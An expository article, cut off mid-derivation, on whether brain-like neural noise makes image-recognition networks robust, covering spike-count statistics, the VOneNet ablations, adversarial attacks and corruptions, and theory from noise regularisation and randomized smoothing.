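# Neural noise as a source of brain-like robustness in artificial networks

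## What is neural noise, and how is it put into an artificial network?

Neural noise, also called trial-to-trial variability, is the variation in a neuron's response across repeated presentations of the same stimulus. When an animal sees the same picture twice, an electrode recording from one of its brain cells picks up a different number of electrical pulses, or spikes, at different moments. By contrast, once an ordinary artificial neural network has been trained, the same image always produces the same numbers at every stage.

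Artificial networks also make mistakes that people don't. A carefully computed change to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, can turn a network's correct answer into a wrong one. Engineers had tried randomness as a defence before 2020. Since then, several groups have modelled the randomness on noise in the brain, mostly in networks that recognise images, and have found those networks harder to fool. It is less clear why the noise helps, or whether the brain's own noise protects it in the same way.

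### Spike counts and the Poisson rule

The usual measurement is a spike count, the number of spikes in a window of fixed length. Over many trials, the counts vary around a mean that depends on the picture. The simplest model of this variation is a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently of one another at some average rate. If the mean count is $\mu$, the probability of exactly $n$ spikes is $\mu^n e^{-\mu}/n!$, and the variance is also $\mu$.

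This is a fair first description of primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. Dapello, Marques and colleagues relied on it to build VOneNet in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). VOneNet is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a standard design for recognising images, with a fixed, noisy model of V1 as its first stage. They scaled that stage to match the mean response of a population of primate V1 neurons to a stimulus, which was 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds.

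At that mean, the Poisson rule gives a variance of 0.324 and a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the mean. The cell stays silent in about 72% of windows, fires once in 23%, and fires twice or more in about 4%. Without a stimulus, the mean count drops to 0.073 and the cell is silent 93% of the time. Someone watching one cell for one window could hardly tell whether there was a picture. Counting for longer reduces the spread relative to the mean. Over a full second at the same rate, the mean is about 13 and the standard deviation is 3.6, or 28% of the mean.

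In VOneNet, Dapello and colleagues approximate Poisson noise by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a variance equal to each unit's activation. This matches the variance of Poisson noise but not the shape of its distribution. For example, a Gaussian with a mean of 0.324 and a standard deviation of 0.57 falls below zero in about 28% of draws, whereas a spike count is never negative.

The Poisson rule has limits as a description of the brain too. In visual cortex the variance of the count usually equals or exceeds the mean, and the excess grows as the response gets stronger. Rupasinghe, Charles and Pillow (2025), in *Continuous partitioning of neuronal variability*, start from an influential account of the excess, which separates a component that reflects the neuron's tuning to the stimulus from fluctuations in its excitability that have nothing to do with the stimulus. In mathematical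 terms, the spikes still follow a Poisson process, but its rate is the product of a stimulus drive and a gain $G$. The gain averages 1, has variance $\sigma_G^2$, and drifts from trial to trial. The count then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}[N] = \mu + \sigma_G^2\,\mu^2 .$$

The first term is the Poisson part, and the second is the gain part. The gain part depends on the square of the mean, so it hardly matters for weak responses but dominates for strong ones. If $\sigma_G^2 = 0.1$, for example, gain adds about 3% to the variance at a mean of 0.324 and more than doubles it at a mean of 13. A model of V1 that works in 25-millisecond windows can therefore leave gain out with little effect on the variance of any one unit, but a model of one-second responses can't.

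Rupasinghe and colleagues point out that the partition applies only to counts in bins of a given size, and they set out to replace it with a continuous-time version. Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015), who recorded many neurons in visual cortex at once, made another refinement in *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*. Their model combines a gain that scales every neuron's drive by the same factor with an additive offset that affects some neurons more than others, and the balance between the two can change over time.

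Averaging over many neurons removes most of the noise that is private to each one, but not fluctuations in gain that the whole population shares. *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations*, a study of a mid-level visual area, treats a significant part of the gain fluctuation as probably common to the population, because changes in wakefulness, reward and expectation would plausibly act on many neurons together.

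### Where the variation comes from

Some neural noise is physical randomness. Photons reach the eye's receptors at irregular intervals. Channels in a cell's membrane, which let charged particles through, open and close at random. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, does not always release a packet of transmitter when a spike arrives, and the number of molecules in a packet varies. These events average out in a large structure, but many of the brain's fibres and synapses are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, and at that scale a few molecules can make a difference.

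Small physical noise can also grow into large spiking noise. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, measured the membrane voltage of visual neurons during stimulation to test whether variable firing reflects equally variable input. The voltage was fairly repeatable, and the firing mechanism was already known to add very little noise. The variability came from the firing threshold. A neuron fires only when its voltage gets high enough, so when the voltage is near that level, a small fluctuation can determine whether it fires. When a small, constant amount of noise passes through such a threshold, the resulting firing rate has a large variance, which grows with the mean. Carandini added that nobody knew what computational advantage this amplification might bring.

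Some of what looks like noise is a signal that the experimenter did not record. *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* reported recordings from more than 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, where ongoing activity reliably encoded a complicated internal state, partly related to what the mouse was doing. When the mouse saw a picture, the response was added to this ongoing activity without interrupting it. Running, head movements and whisking all contribute to the activity, according to *Facemap*, a framework for predicting neural activity from movements of the mouse's face. If the experimenter did not film the mouse, the effects of these movements would look like trial-to-trial variability.

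In monkeys, however, movements drive little of the activity in visual cortex, which matters here because VOneNet is modelled on the primate visual system. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, filmed the faces and bodies of two macaques while recording 900 neural units in V1 and neighbouring visual areas. They then tested whether adding the movements to a statistical model improved its predictions of the activity. When the animals could look wherever they liked, movements helped to predict 67% of the units, using a low threshold of an extra 0.1% of variance explained. When the animals held their gaze on a spot, so that the researchers knew what was falling on the retina, the share dropped to 5%. Most of the apparent movement signal came from eye movements changing the image on the retina. In the one monkey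 that also did an attention task, shifts of attention changed the responses about ten times as much as movements did.

Movement therefore explains little of the variability in primate visual cortex, but the rest is not necessarily random. The model in *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* combined the stimulus, the animal's behaviour and the brain's internal dynamics, and it accounted for 27% of the variability of single neurons in visual cortex and 53% of the variance of averaged population activity. The remainder could come from molecular chance, unmeasured signals, or the model's failure to make full use of its inputs. "Neural noise" is thus a label for variation, whatever its cause. In an artificial network, the noise comes from a random number generator, so its cause is known and it carries no information.

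### Noise in inputs, in activity and in weights

An artificial network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its incoming values $x_i$ by weights $w_i$, adds the products, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right labels. A designer can add random numbers at any of three points in this process.

Noise in the inputs alters the pixels before the network processes them. Noise in unit activity alters what a unit passes on, and is the nearest counterpart to the neural noise that physiologists measure. Networks with a stochastic front end, such as VOneNet, have this kind of noise after their first processing stage. Noise in the weights alters the strengths of the connections, a little like unreliable synapses. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues,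 2026) lists earlier defences of each type, including parametric noise injection, which works on either activity or weights.

Where the noise is added affects how far training can reduce its effect. Suppose the random numbers are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. Adding them to a unit's inputs gives its sum a variance of $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, while adding them to the weights gives it a variance of $\sigma^2 \sum_i x_i^2$. Training can reduce the effect of input noise by finding weights that respond to strong patterns and let through less noise relative to the signal. Weight noise grows with the strength of the input, whatever the weights are. The designer sets the size of activity noise directly, but if that size is fixed, training can make the noise relatively small by making the activations larger. VOneNet prevents this by keeping the weights before its noise fixed.

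Noise can also be independent across units, as in VOneNet, or correlated, so that the noise in some units rises and falls together. The noise covariance is a table of how strongly the noise in each pair of units varies together. According to Preble and colleagues, most work on artificial networks has neglected such correlations, although shared gain produces many of them in the brain.

When noise is added matters as much as where. If a designer adds noise only during training, the network trains on many jittered versions of each example and afterwards gives one fixed answer per image. If the noise stays on permanently, as it does in VOneNet and in the brain, two runs on the same image can give different answers. A network with permanent noise may resist an attack because training with noise changed what it learned, or because the randomness interferes with the attack as it happens. Only the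 first explanation can apply to a network that had noise only during training.

### Attacks, corruptions and comparison with the brain

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a network err. For instance, an attacker might add a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog so that the network labels it a bird while a person still sees a dog.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make, measured by a stated norm (a rule for turning many pixel changes into one size). Accuracy under attack means little unless both the norm and the budget are given. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255 lets every value move by one brightness level out of the 256 in an ordinary digital image. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker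 with an $L_2$ budget of 0.6 could change one colour value by 0.6 or make much smaller changes across the whole picture. The $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Dapello and colleagues used all three norms, and attacks with budgets of 1/255 ($L_\infty$), 0.6 ($L_2$) and 160 ($L_1$) cut the accuracy of three standard networks nearly to chance.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the network's weights and usually uses projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how the network's error would change with each pixel, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the error, trims the total change back to the budget, and repeats. When the network is noisy, each calculation is noisy too, so a competent attacker averages several before each step. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights but may, for example, try changes and observe the network's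 outputs.

Adversarial training defends against adversarial attacks by training the network on perturbed images, correctly labelled, until it learns to resist them. This makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Dapello and colleagues compared ResNet50, a widely used image network, with a version trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the adversarially trained version got 52.3% right under a panel of white-box attacks, compared with 16.4% for the standard one. On clean images, it got 62.4% right, compared with 75.6% for the standard one.

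A common corruption is an ordinary degradation of an image, such as blur, snow or pixel noise, that isn't designed to fool a network. The test set ImageNet-C contains 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity each. The standard ResNet50 averaged 38.8% accuracy on it, and the adversarially trained version did worse, at 32.3%. Resistance to one kind of disturbance therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to another, so any claim of robustness needs to specify the disturbance.

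Neural predictivity measures how much of the variation in recorded brain responses can be predicted from a network's internal activity. Dapello and colleagues used recordings of 102 macaque V1 neurons and 450 images. They fitted a linear regression on 90% of the images to predict each neuron's responses from the network's activity, tested it on the remaining 10%, and repeated this until every image had been used for testing. A score of 0.3 would mean that the network's activity accounts for 30% of the variance. The score depends on which images drive a neuron and how strongly, so a network without noise can still score well.

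### The hypothesis

The idea that neural noise is a source of brain-like robustness bundles together claims that could be true or false separately.

One claim is that noise makes networks robust. This is the easiest claim to test, by training the same network with and without noise, attacking both versions, and comparing the results. The comparison is fair only if the attack accounts for the randomness. Adversarial perturbations and common corruptions need separate tests.

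Another claim is that noise makes networks more like brains, in the sense that their internal activity matches neural recordings better. This is different from the claim that noise makes networks more robust, although the two properties are related. Dapello and colleagues found, across 30 networks, that those which predicted V1 responses better also resisted white-box attacks better. But their own network, VOneNet, explained V1 responses almost equally well with and without its noise, while its robustness differed markedly.

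The most ambitious claim is that noise makes a network robust by pushing it to learn the features humans use. Some patterns in an image help predict its label but can be reversed by a small perturbation; researchers call these non-robust features. A network that relies on them does well on clean photographs but fails when an attacker adds such perturbations. People seem not to rely on them, since these attacks don't change human judgements. Noise is said to make these patterns too unreliable to be worth learning, so the network learns more robust ones instead. If so, the gain in robustness and the likeness to the brain have a common cause. Otherwise, noise might still protect a network by disrupting the attacker's calculations or by making its answers change less between similar images, without bringing it closer to human vision.

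Preble and colleagues also reason from networks to brains, suggesting that if structured noise makes artificial networks more robust, the structured noise in the brain is more likely to serve a purpose. That may be so, but the two kinds of noise are not obviously the same. A random number generator adds only disturbance, while some of the variability in cortex reflects the animal's attention, arousal or movement. The brain may use those signals for purposes unrelated to robustness.

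## What does a noisy model of visual cortex do for the network behind it?

To build a VOneNet, Dapello and colleagues replaced the first block of layers in an existing image network with the VOneBlock, a fixed model of V1. They then trained the layers behind it on ImageNet in the usual way. They did this with ResNet50, the older AlexNet, and CORnet-S, a shallow network whose layers correspond to areas of the primate visual system. Most of their experiments use the ResNet50 version, VOneResNet50. They could remove each part of the VOneBlock separately, so their results help to distinguish the effects of the noise from those of the filters in front of it.

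### From pixels to noisy responses

The VOneBlock starts with Gabor filters, which are small patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edges. Physiologists have long used them to describe the patterns that V1 neurons respond to. The weight of a filter at position $(x, y)$ is

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_\theta^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y_\theta^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x_\theta+\phi).$$

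Here $x_\theta$ and $y_\theta$ are distances across and along the stripes, which lie at angle $\theta$. The frequency $f$ sets how fine the stripes are, $\phi$ shifts them sideways, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the patch. The filter multiplies each pixel by the weight at that position and adds up the products, so its output is large where the image has an edge or stripe of the right angle and width.

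Dapello and colleagues drew the settings for their network's filters at random, once, instead of having the network learn its filters as usual. The orientations, stripe widths and patch sizes came from published measurements of what primate V1 neurons prefer, and the sideways shift of the stripes was uniformly random. To convert the widths and sizes from degrees of the visual field to pixels, they treated each image as spanning 8 degrees. The resulting filters vary much more in size and fineness than learned filters, and each covers 25 by 25 pixels, compared with 7 by 7 in ResNet50.

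Half of the 512 filters feed units modelled on V1's simple cells, and half feed units modelled on its complex cells. A simple cell passes on a positive filter output and replaces a negative one with zero, so it responds only when the filter's stripes line up with the image. A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, with outputs $C_\phi$ and $C_{\phi+\pi/2}$, and responds with $\sqrt{(C_\phi^2+C_{\phi+\pi/2}^2)/2}$, which hardly changes when the pattern slides sideways.

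The last step adds the noise. If a unit's response is $r$, on the scale of spike counts in 25 milliseconds, the unit passes on

$$r+\sqrt{r}\,z,$$

where $z$ is a fresh draw, separate for each unit, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With 512 filters at each of 56 by 56 positions, that makes about 1.6 million draws per image, in training and in use alike.

This form of noise also allows a fair test of the network's robustness to attack. True Poisson counts jump between whole numbers, so an attacker could not calculate how a small change to a pixel affects the error, and the network would look robust only because that calculation had failed. In the formula above, $z$ is a fixed number once the computer has drawn it, so the attacker can do the calculation.

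A transition layer then compresses the 512 channels to the 64 that the rest of ResNet50 takes as input. It is the first layer that training can change. For instance, training can find weights that average over units carrying similar information, which cancels some of the independent noise.

### How the attacks dealt with the noise

Dapello and colleagues attacked VOneNets with projected gradient descent, computing gradients through the VOneBlock back to the pixels. Each gradient is the direction in pixel space that raises the error fastest in a given run. To reduce the effect of the noise, they ran the image 10 times at every step and averaged the 10 gradients. Averaging 10 independent samples divides the standard deviation of the random part by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

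The white-box score is an average over six attacks: three with budgets of 1/255 ($L_\infty$), 0.6 ($L_2$) and 160 ($L_1$), and three with a quarter of those budgets. All six budgets are very small. An ordinary screen could not display a change as small as the lower $L_\infty$ budget, 1/1020.

Averaging the gradients lowered VOneResNet50's mean accuracy under attack only from 52.8% to 51.1%, but its accuracy against the $L_\infty$ attack at 1/255 fell further, from 36.4% to 30.3%. One of the referees for Dapello and colleagues was worried by these numbers, because the units are so weakly active that noise swamps their signal, and 10 samples might therefore be too few. The referee also objected that the tests used only one type of attack, with small steps, and that dozens of earlier defences had looked robust until someone attacked them properly.

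Dapello and colleagues added further controls to the October 2020 revision of their preprint. On a subset of 500 images, with perturbations limited to 1/255, they tried attacks with larger steps and up to 128 gradient samples. VOneResNet50's accuracy fell from about 29% to 26%, while the standard ResNet50 scored 0.8%. Raising the number of steps from 64 to 1,000 lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy by only another half point. The referee supported acceptance but remained "somewhat skeptical", partly because nobody had explained why the VOneBlock should work.

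### The gains and their price

The comparison included two ResNet50s with other defences. One was the adversarially trained version. The other was trained on images with added noise, designed to confuse it as much as possible, and on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks. It held the record for robustness to common corruptions at the time. The table gives the ImageNet accuracies that Dapello and colleagues reported.

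| Network | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50 with corruption training | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

VOneResNet50 is almost as accurate under attack as an adversarially trained network and 9 points more accurate on clean images. Its training doesn't require generating adversarial images, which is the compute-intensive part of adversarial training. The VOneBlock also made AlexNet and CORnet-S more robust.

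VOneResNet50 doesn't come first in any column, however. Dapello and colleagues base their claim that it outperforms the other defences on the average of the white-box and corruption scores, which is 45.6% for VOneResNet50 and 42.3% for adversarial training. The near-tie under attack also depends on the small perturbation budgets. The VOneBlock lets ResNet50 withstand perturbations about four times as large for the same accuracy, but VOneResNet50's accuracy falls nearly to chance at 4/255, the budget used in the adversarial training.

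Accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 1.2 points on average, which the area chair at NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, described as marginal. The changes were much larger for some types of corruption. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images and from 26.1% to 35.7% on images blurred as if through frosted glass, but fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on foggy images and from 38.8% to 28.5% on low-contrast ones.

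### Taking the VOneBlock apart

Dapello and colleagues then changed one component of the VOneBlock at a time, trained a new network behind each altered version, and repeated the tests. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the complete VOneResNet50.

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn uniformly, not from V1 data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
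| No fine-striped filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No coarse-striped filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Noise matters far more than anything else for resisting attacks. Without it, accuracy under white-box attack falls to 20.5%, only 4 points above the standard ResNet50. But removing the noise raises accuracy on corrupted images, to 41.5%. So the filters account for all of the small average gain on corruptions, and the noise for most of the gain under attack. One referee had suspected this and objected that a combined score obscured it.

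The noise also makes VOneResNet50 bad at fog and low contrast. Removing it recovered 12.0 of the 13.5 points lost in fog and 10.0 of the 10.3 lost at low contrast. The likely reason is the Poisson rule. A unit with response $r$ has noise of size $\sqrt{r}$, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also $\sqrt{r}$. If fog cuts the response to a quarter, the ratio halves. But removing the noise also lost 5.5 points on frosted-glass blur and 4.0 on pixelation. Training with noise therefore helped against some disturbances and hurt against others, and its largest effect by far was on tiny computed perturbations.

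In the top row of the table, filters with settings drawn evenly from the biological range resisted attacks just as well as filters that followed the measured V1 distributions, which fits poorly with the idea that biological detail matters. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, a 2023 follow-up, revisited this comparison with the noise removed from both versions, so its results are about the filters and not the noise.

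### Noise works better behind the V1 filters

Dapello and colleagues tested the noise without the rest of the VOneBlock by adding the same noise after the first block of a plain ResNet50, both in training and in use. It helped, but less than half as much as the complete VOneBlock.

The average of white-box and corruption accuracy is 27.6% for ResNet50 and 45.6% for VOneResNet50, a gain of 18.0 points. The V1 filters without noise add about 3.4 points, and putting noise after them adds the other 14.6. Dapello and colleagues report that the filters more than double the benefit of the noise, so noise alone must have added less than 7.3 points to the plain ResNet50. The separate gains from filters and noise therefore total less than 10.7 points, and at least 7 of the 18 points come from combining the two.

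A referee wondered whether this was an artefact of scale, since the same noise would be relatively weaker in ResNet50 if its activations were larger than those in the VOneBlock. According to the published paper, Dapello and colleagues first rescaled ResNet50's activations to the V1 range. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference either, since versions of the VOneBlock with 64 or 128 channels resisted attacks better than the standard one with 512.

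But the two first stages still differ in several ways. The V1 filters are larger and more varied, and they include complex cells. They are also fixed, whereas training can change ResNet50's first layer. A trainable layer could adapt to the noise, for instance by devoting several channels to the same pattern so that later layers can average them. The published ablations don't include a ResNet50 with its learned filters frozen before the noise is added. That comparison would show whether the shape of the V1 filters matters or only that they are fixed.

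In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) repeated the ablations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They found that neither the filters nor the noise alone gave meaningful robustness to much larger perturbations of up to 8/255.

Noise can also improve robustness when combined with a filter unrelated to V1. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the pixels and then applied a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while keeping its edges sharp. On CIFAR-10, an $L_\infty$ attack at about 8/255 reduced a standard network's accuracy to 0.2%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 1.0% with the filter alone, 25.5% with the noise alone, and 36.5% with both. For four of the five attacks tested, using both improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains.

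Their geometric explanation is that each image is surrounded by regions of slightly altered images that the network gets wrong. A smoothing filter pulls an altered image back towards the original, which works unless the bad region comes very close to the original. Noise moves the altered image in a random direction, which works if the bad region is a thin strand but fails if it is a large blob. Each defence therefore covers cases that the other misses.

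This may not carry over to VOneNet. A Gabor filter picks out stripes and does not restore a damaged image. VOneNet also reverses the order, filtering first and adding noise afterwards. When Stalder and colleagues used that order, accuracy under the same attack was 28.1%, barely above the 26.3% expected from adding the separate gains. On a set of larger photographs in ten classes, noise alone did about as well as the combination. So noise and filters don't always reinforce each other, and why they do in VOneNet is still unclear.

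### Switching the noise off during the attack

Dapello and colleagues switched off the noise in the trained VOneResNet50, both while computing the attacks and while testing the network on them, to separate the noise's effect during training from its effect during an attack.

The network trained with noise kept over half of its gain in robustness when the noise was turned off for testing. The full gain was from 16.4% to 51.1%, so its white-box accuracy must have stayed above about 34%. A network of the same design that had never had noise scored 20.5%. Neither network was random during the test, and they differed only in whether noise was present while the back end was learning, so that difference must account for the gap of at least 13 points. This is the best evidence in the 2020 experiments that noise constrains training by changing what the later layers learn. The rest of the gain appears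 only when the noise is on.

Projected gradient descent can also miss perturbations that would fool a network without noise if the network's error hardly changes around each image. Dapello and colleagues therefore tested the quiet network with another white-box attack, which searches along the boundary between right and wrong answers for the smallest perturbation that works. Accuracies were nearly the same under both attacks.

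Training with noise doesn't always make a network much more robust to white-box attacks. The corruption-trained ResNet50 had also learned from noisy images, but its white-box accuracy was only 0.9 points above the standard network's. Its noise was added to the pixels, while VOneNet adds noise after the filters. However, the two networks also differ in the size and pattern of the noise and in the training images, so this comparison can't show that the noise's location explains the difference in robustness.

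The result of the switching-off test does hold outside vision. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording, out of 793 possible words. The front end was a model of the ear, followed by Gaussian noise of fixed size. Networks that had noise only during training were more robust than networks that never had it, and leaving the noise on during the attack made them almost as robust as adversarially trained networks. Robustness increased with the amount of noise up to a point, then declined.

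The same study examined how the networks' internal responses spread out across many slightly perturbed versions of one sound. The noise-trained network resembled an adversarially trained one on this measure only when its noise was switched off. When the noise was on, the responses to clean and slightly perturbed sounds overlapped at the noisy stage, so a simple classifier could hardly distinguish them. The 2021 paper did not explain why noise protects more when it follows biologically inspired filters than when it follows standard ones.

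A VOneNet and an adversarially trained network differ in how they respond to video. As a video plays, a network's internal responses trace a path from frame to frame, and *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measured how sharply these paths bend. Adversarial training made them straighter. In a VOneNet with a CORnet-S back end, the paths bent more in the later layers. The researchers also ran this model with its noise set to zero to check whether the noise was responsible. They concluded that a more brain-like front end isn't enough to straighten the responses of later layers, and that the straightening comes from adversarial training, not from robustness itself.

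## Why would noise make a network robust?

VOneResNet50 kept more than half of its extra robustness when Dapello and colleagues switched its noise off after training, so training with noise must have changed what the later layers learned. Theory from before VOneNet helps explain how. Noise during training acts as a penalty on sensitivity to small changes. Noise that stays on after training can also give a mathematical guarantee of robustness, provided the network answers by majority vote over many noisy runs.

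### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Suppose a network with one output $y(x)$ is learning to match a target $t$, and its error on an example is $\frac12(y(x)-t)^2$. During training, each input $x_i$ gets an added random number $\xi_i$. These numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\eta^2$. If they are small, the output for the noisy input is approximately

$$y(x+\xi)\approx y(x)+\sum_i \xi_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

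The first derivative $\partial y/\partial x_i$ is the output's sensitivity to input $i$, or how much the output changes per unit change in that input. The second derivatives describe how these sensitivities change as the inputs change.

The next step is to put this expression into the error and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\xi_i$ average to zero. Products $\xi_i\xi_j$ also average to zero unless $i=j$, when they average to $\eta^2$. That leaves

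$$\frac12(y-t)^2+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2+\frac{\eta^2}{2}(y-t)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The first term is the ordinary error and the second is a penalty on sensitivity. The third is awkward because it can be negative, but *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that it is negligible at the minimum of the error. There, the output for each input is the average of the targets for that input, apart from a correction of order $\eta^2$. The average of $y-t$ over those targets is therefore also of order $\eta^2$, even if individual errors are large. This makes the third term of order $\eta^4$, which is small enough to ignore.

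So training with small input noise is equivalent to training without noise on the ordinary error plus the penalty, given plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. But VOneNet's noise is larger than its average signal, so the result is a guide only to the direction of the effect there, not its size.

The same sensitivities determine how much damage an attack can do. The square root of the sum of their squares is written $\|\nabla y\|$. A small change of $L_2$ size $\varepsilon$ can move the output by at most about $\varepsilon\|\nabla y\|$, and noise with standard deviation $\eta$ on every input typically moves it by $\eta\|\nabla y\|$. Noise with standard deviation 0.25 on every colour value therefore disturbs the output about as much as the worst change of $L_2$ size 0.25.

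The noise is far larger than that change. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise of 0.25 on each has an $L_2$ size of about $0.25\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 97. An attacker gets the same effect from a change 388 times smaller, because every part of the attack pushes the output the same way, while random pushes mostly cancel. This is why a network can withstand visible noise and still fail on an invisible attack, and why noise has to be large to be of much use as a defence.

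Networks that classify images usually train on a different error, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Bishop worked out the penalty for this error too. For a yes-or-no network that turns a score $a$ into a probability $y$ with the S-shaped logistic function, the penalty is proportional to $y(1-y)\sum_i(\partial a/\partial x_i)^2$. The factor $y(1-y)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. If the score is equally sensitive to changes in the input, the penalty is therefore about 25 times stronger on ambiguous images than on easy ones.

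### A guarantee from voting over noisy copies

A penalty reduces sensitivity only on average, while randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for individual images. The method makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this vote can withstand. If the classifier gives the most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change with an $L_2$ size below

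$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean, and $\Phi^{-1}$ runs the calculation backwards.

For example, suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog" and the other 10% "bird". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$, the radius is $R=0.64$. An attacker who changes the image by less than that can't make "bird" the most common label, whatever method they use.

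The proof is based on the classifier most vulnerable to the attacker's change among all those that label 90% of the noisy copies "dog". That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, with all the wrong answers on the far side. The boundary lies $1.28\sigma$, or 0.64, from the image. A change of 0.3 moves the noisy copies $0.6\sigma$ towards it, and the share labelled "dog" falls to $\Phi(1.28-0.6)$, about 75%. The share falls to 50% only when the change reaches 0.64. Any other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as large a share after the same change, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network's design.

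Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, adding the same level of noise that they later used for the vote. They estimated the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies of each of 500 test images, which took 110 seconds per image. Each guarantee had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The table gives their results at the best noise level for each radius.

| Guaranteed $L_2$ radius | Correct on clean images | Correct, with the guarantee | Noise $\sigma$ |
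|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The smallest radius in the table is slightly below VOneNet's larger $L_2$ budget of 0.6, but it covers the smaller $L_\infty$ budget, because changing all 150,528 values by 1/1020 gives an $L_2$ size of 0.38. The larger $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255 gives 1.52, well outside the radius. These figures are from 2019, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later improvements, including training the underlying classifier on adversarial images, choosing $\sigma$ to maximize the radius, and using other noise distributions to protect against changes measured by other norms.

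The theorem doesn't apply to VOneNet as it stands, because VOneNet runs each image only once, takes no vote, and adds noise after the filters, in an amount that grows with the response. But the two share a mechanism. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random changes as drowning out the small adversarial ones, and that can happen at any stage of a network.

They also found that voting does nothing if a classifier is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted inputs and checks the sign of the total. Symmetric noise raises the total as often as it lowers it, so the vote always agrees with the answer for the clean image. Voting helps when the boundary between classes is jagged, because it averages over the spikes. A linear classifier is therefore useful for studying the effect of noise during training separately from the effect of voting.

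### Which features survive training with noise

A linear classifier might have to separate two equally common classes using two independent features. Feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. B is much fainter than A but more reliable, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero and A's is only one. Using B alone, the classifier would be right 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for A alone. But B is a non-robust feature, since a change of 0.2 makes a typical member of one class look like a typical member of the other.

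The best weight for each feature is proportional to its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and $0.1/0.0025=40$ for B. Minimising squared error gives the same ratio. The score then has a mean of $1\times1+40\times0.1=5$ and a variance of $1^2\times1+40^2\times0.0025=5$, so accuracy is $\Phi(5/\sqrt5)$, or 98.7%. An attacker who shifts each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction lowers the score by $41\varepsilon$. A shift of $5/41$, or 0.12, brings the average example to the boundary.

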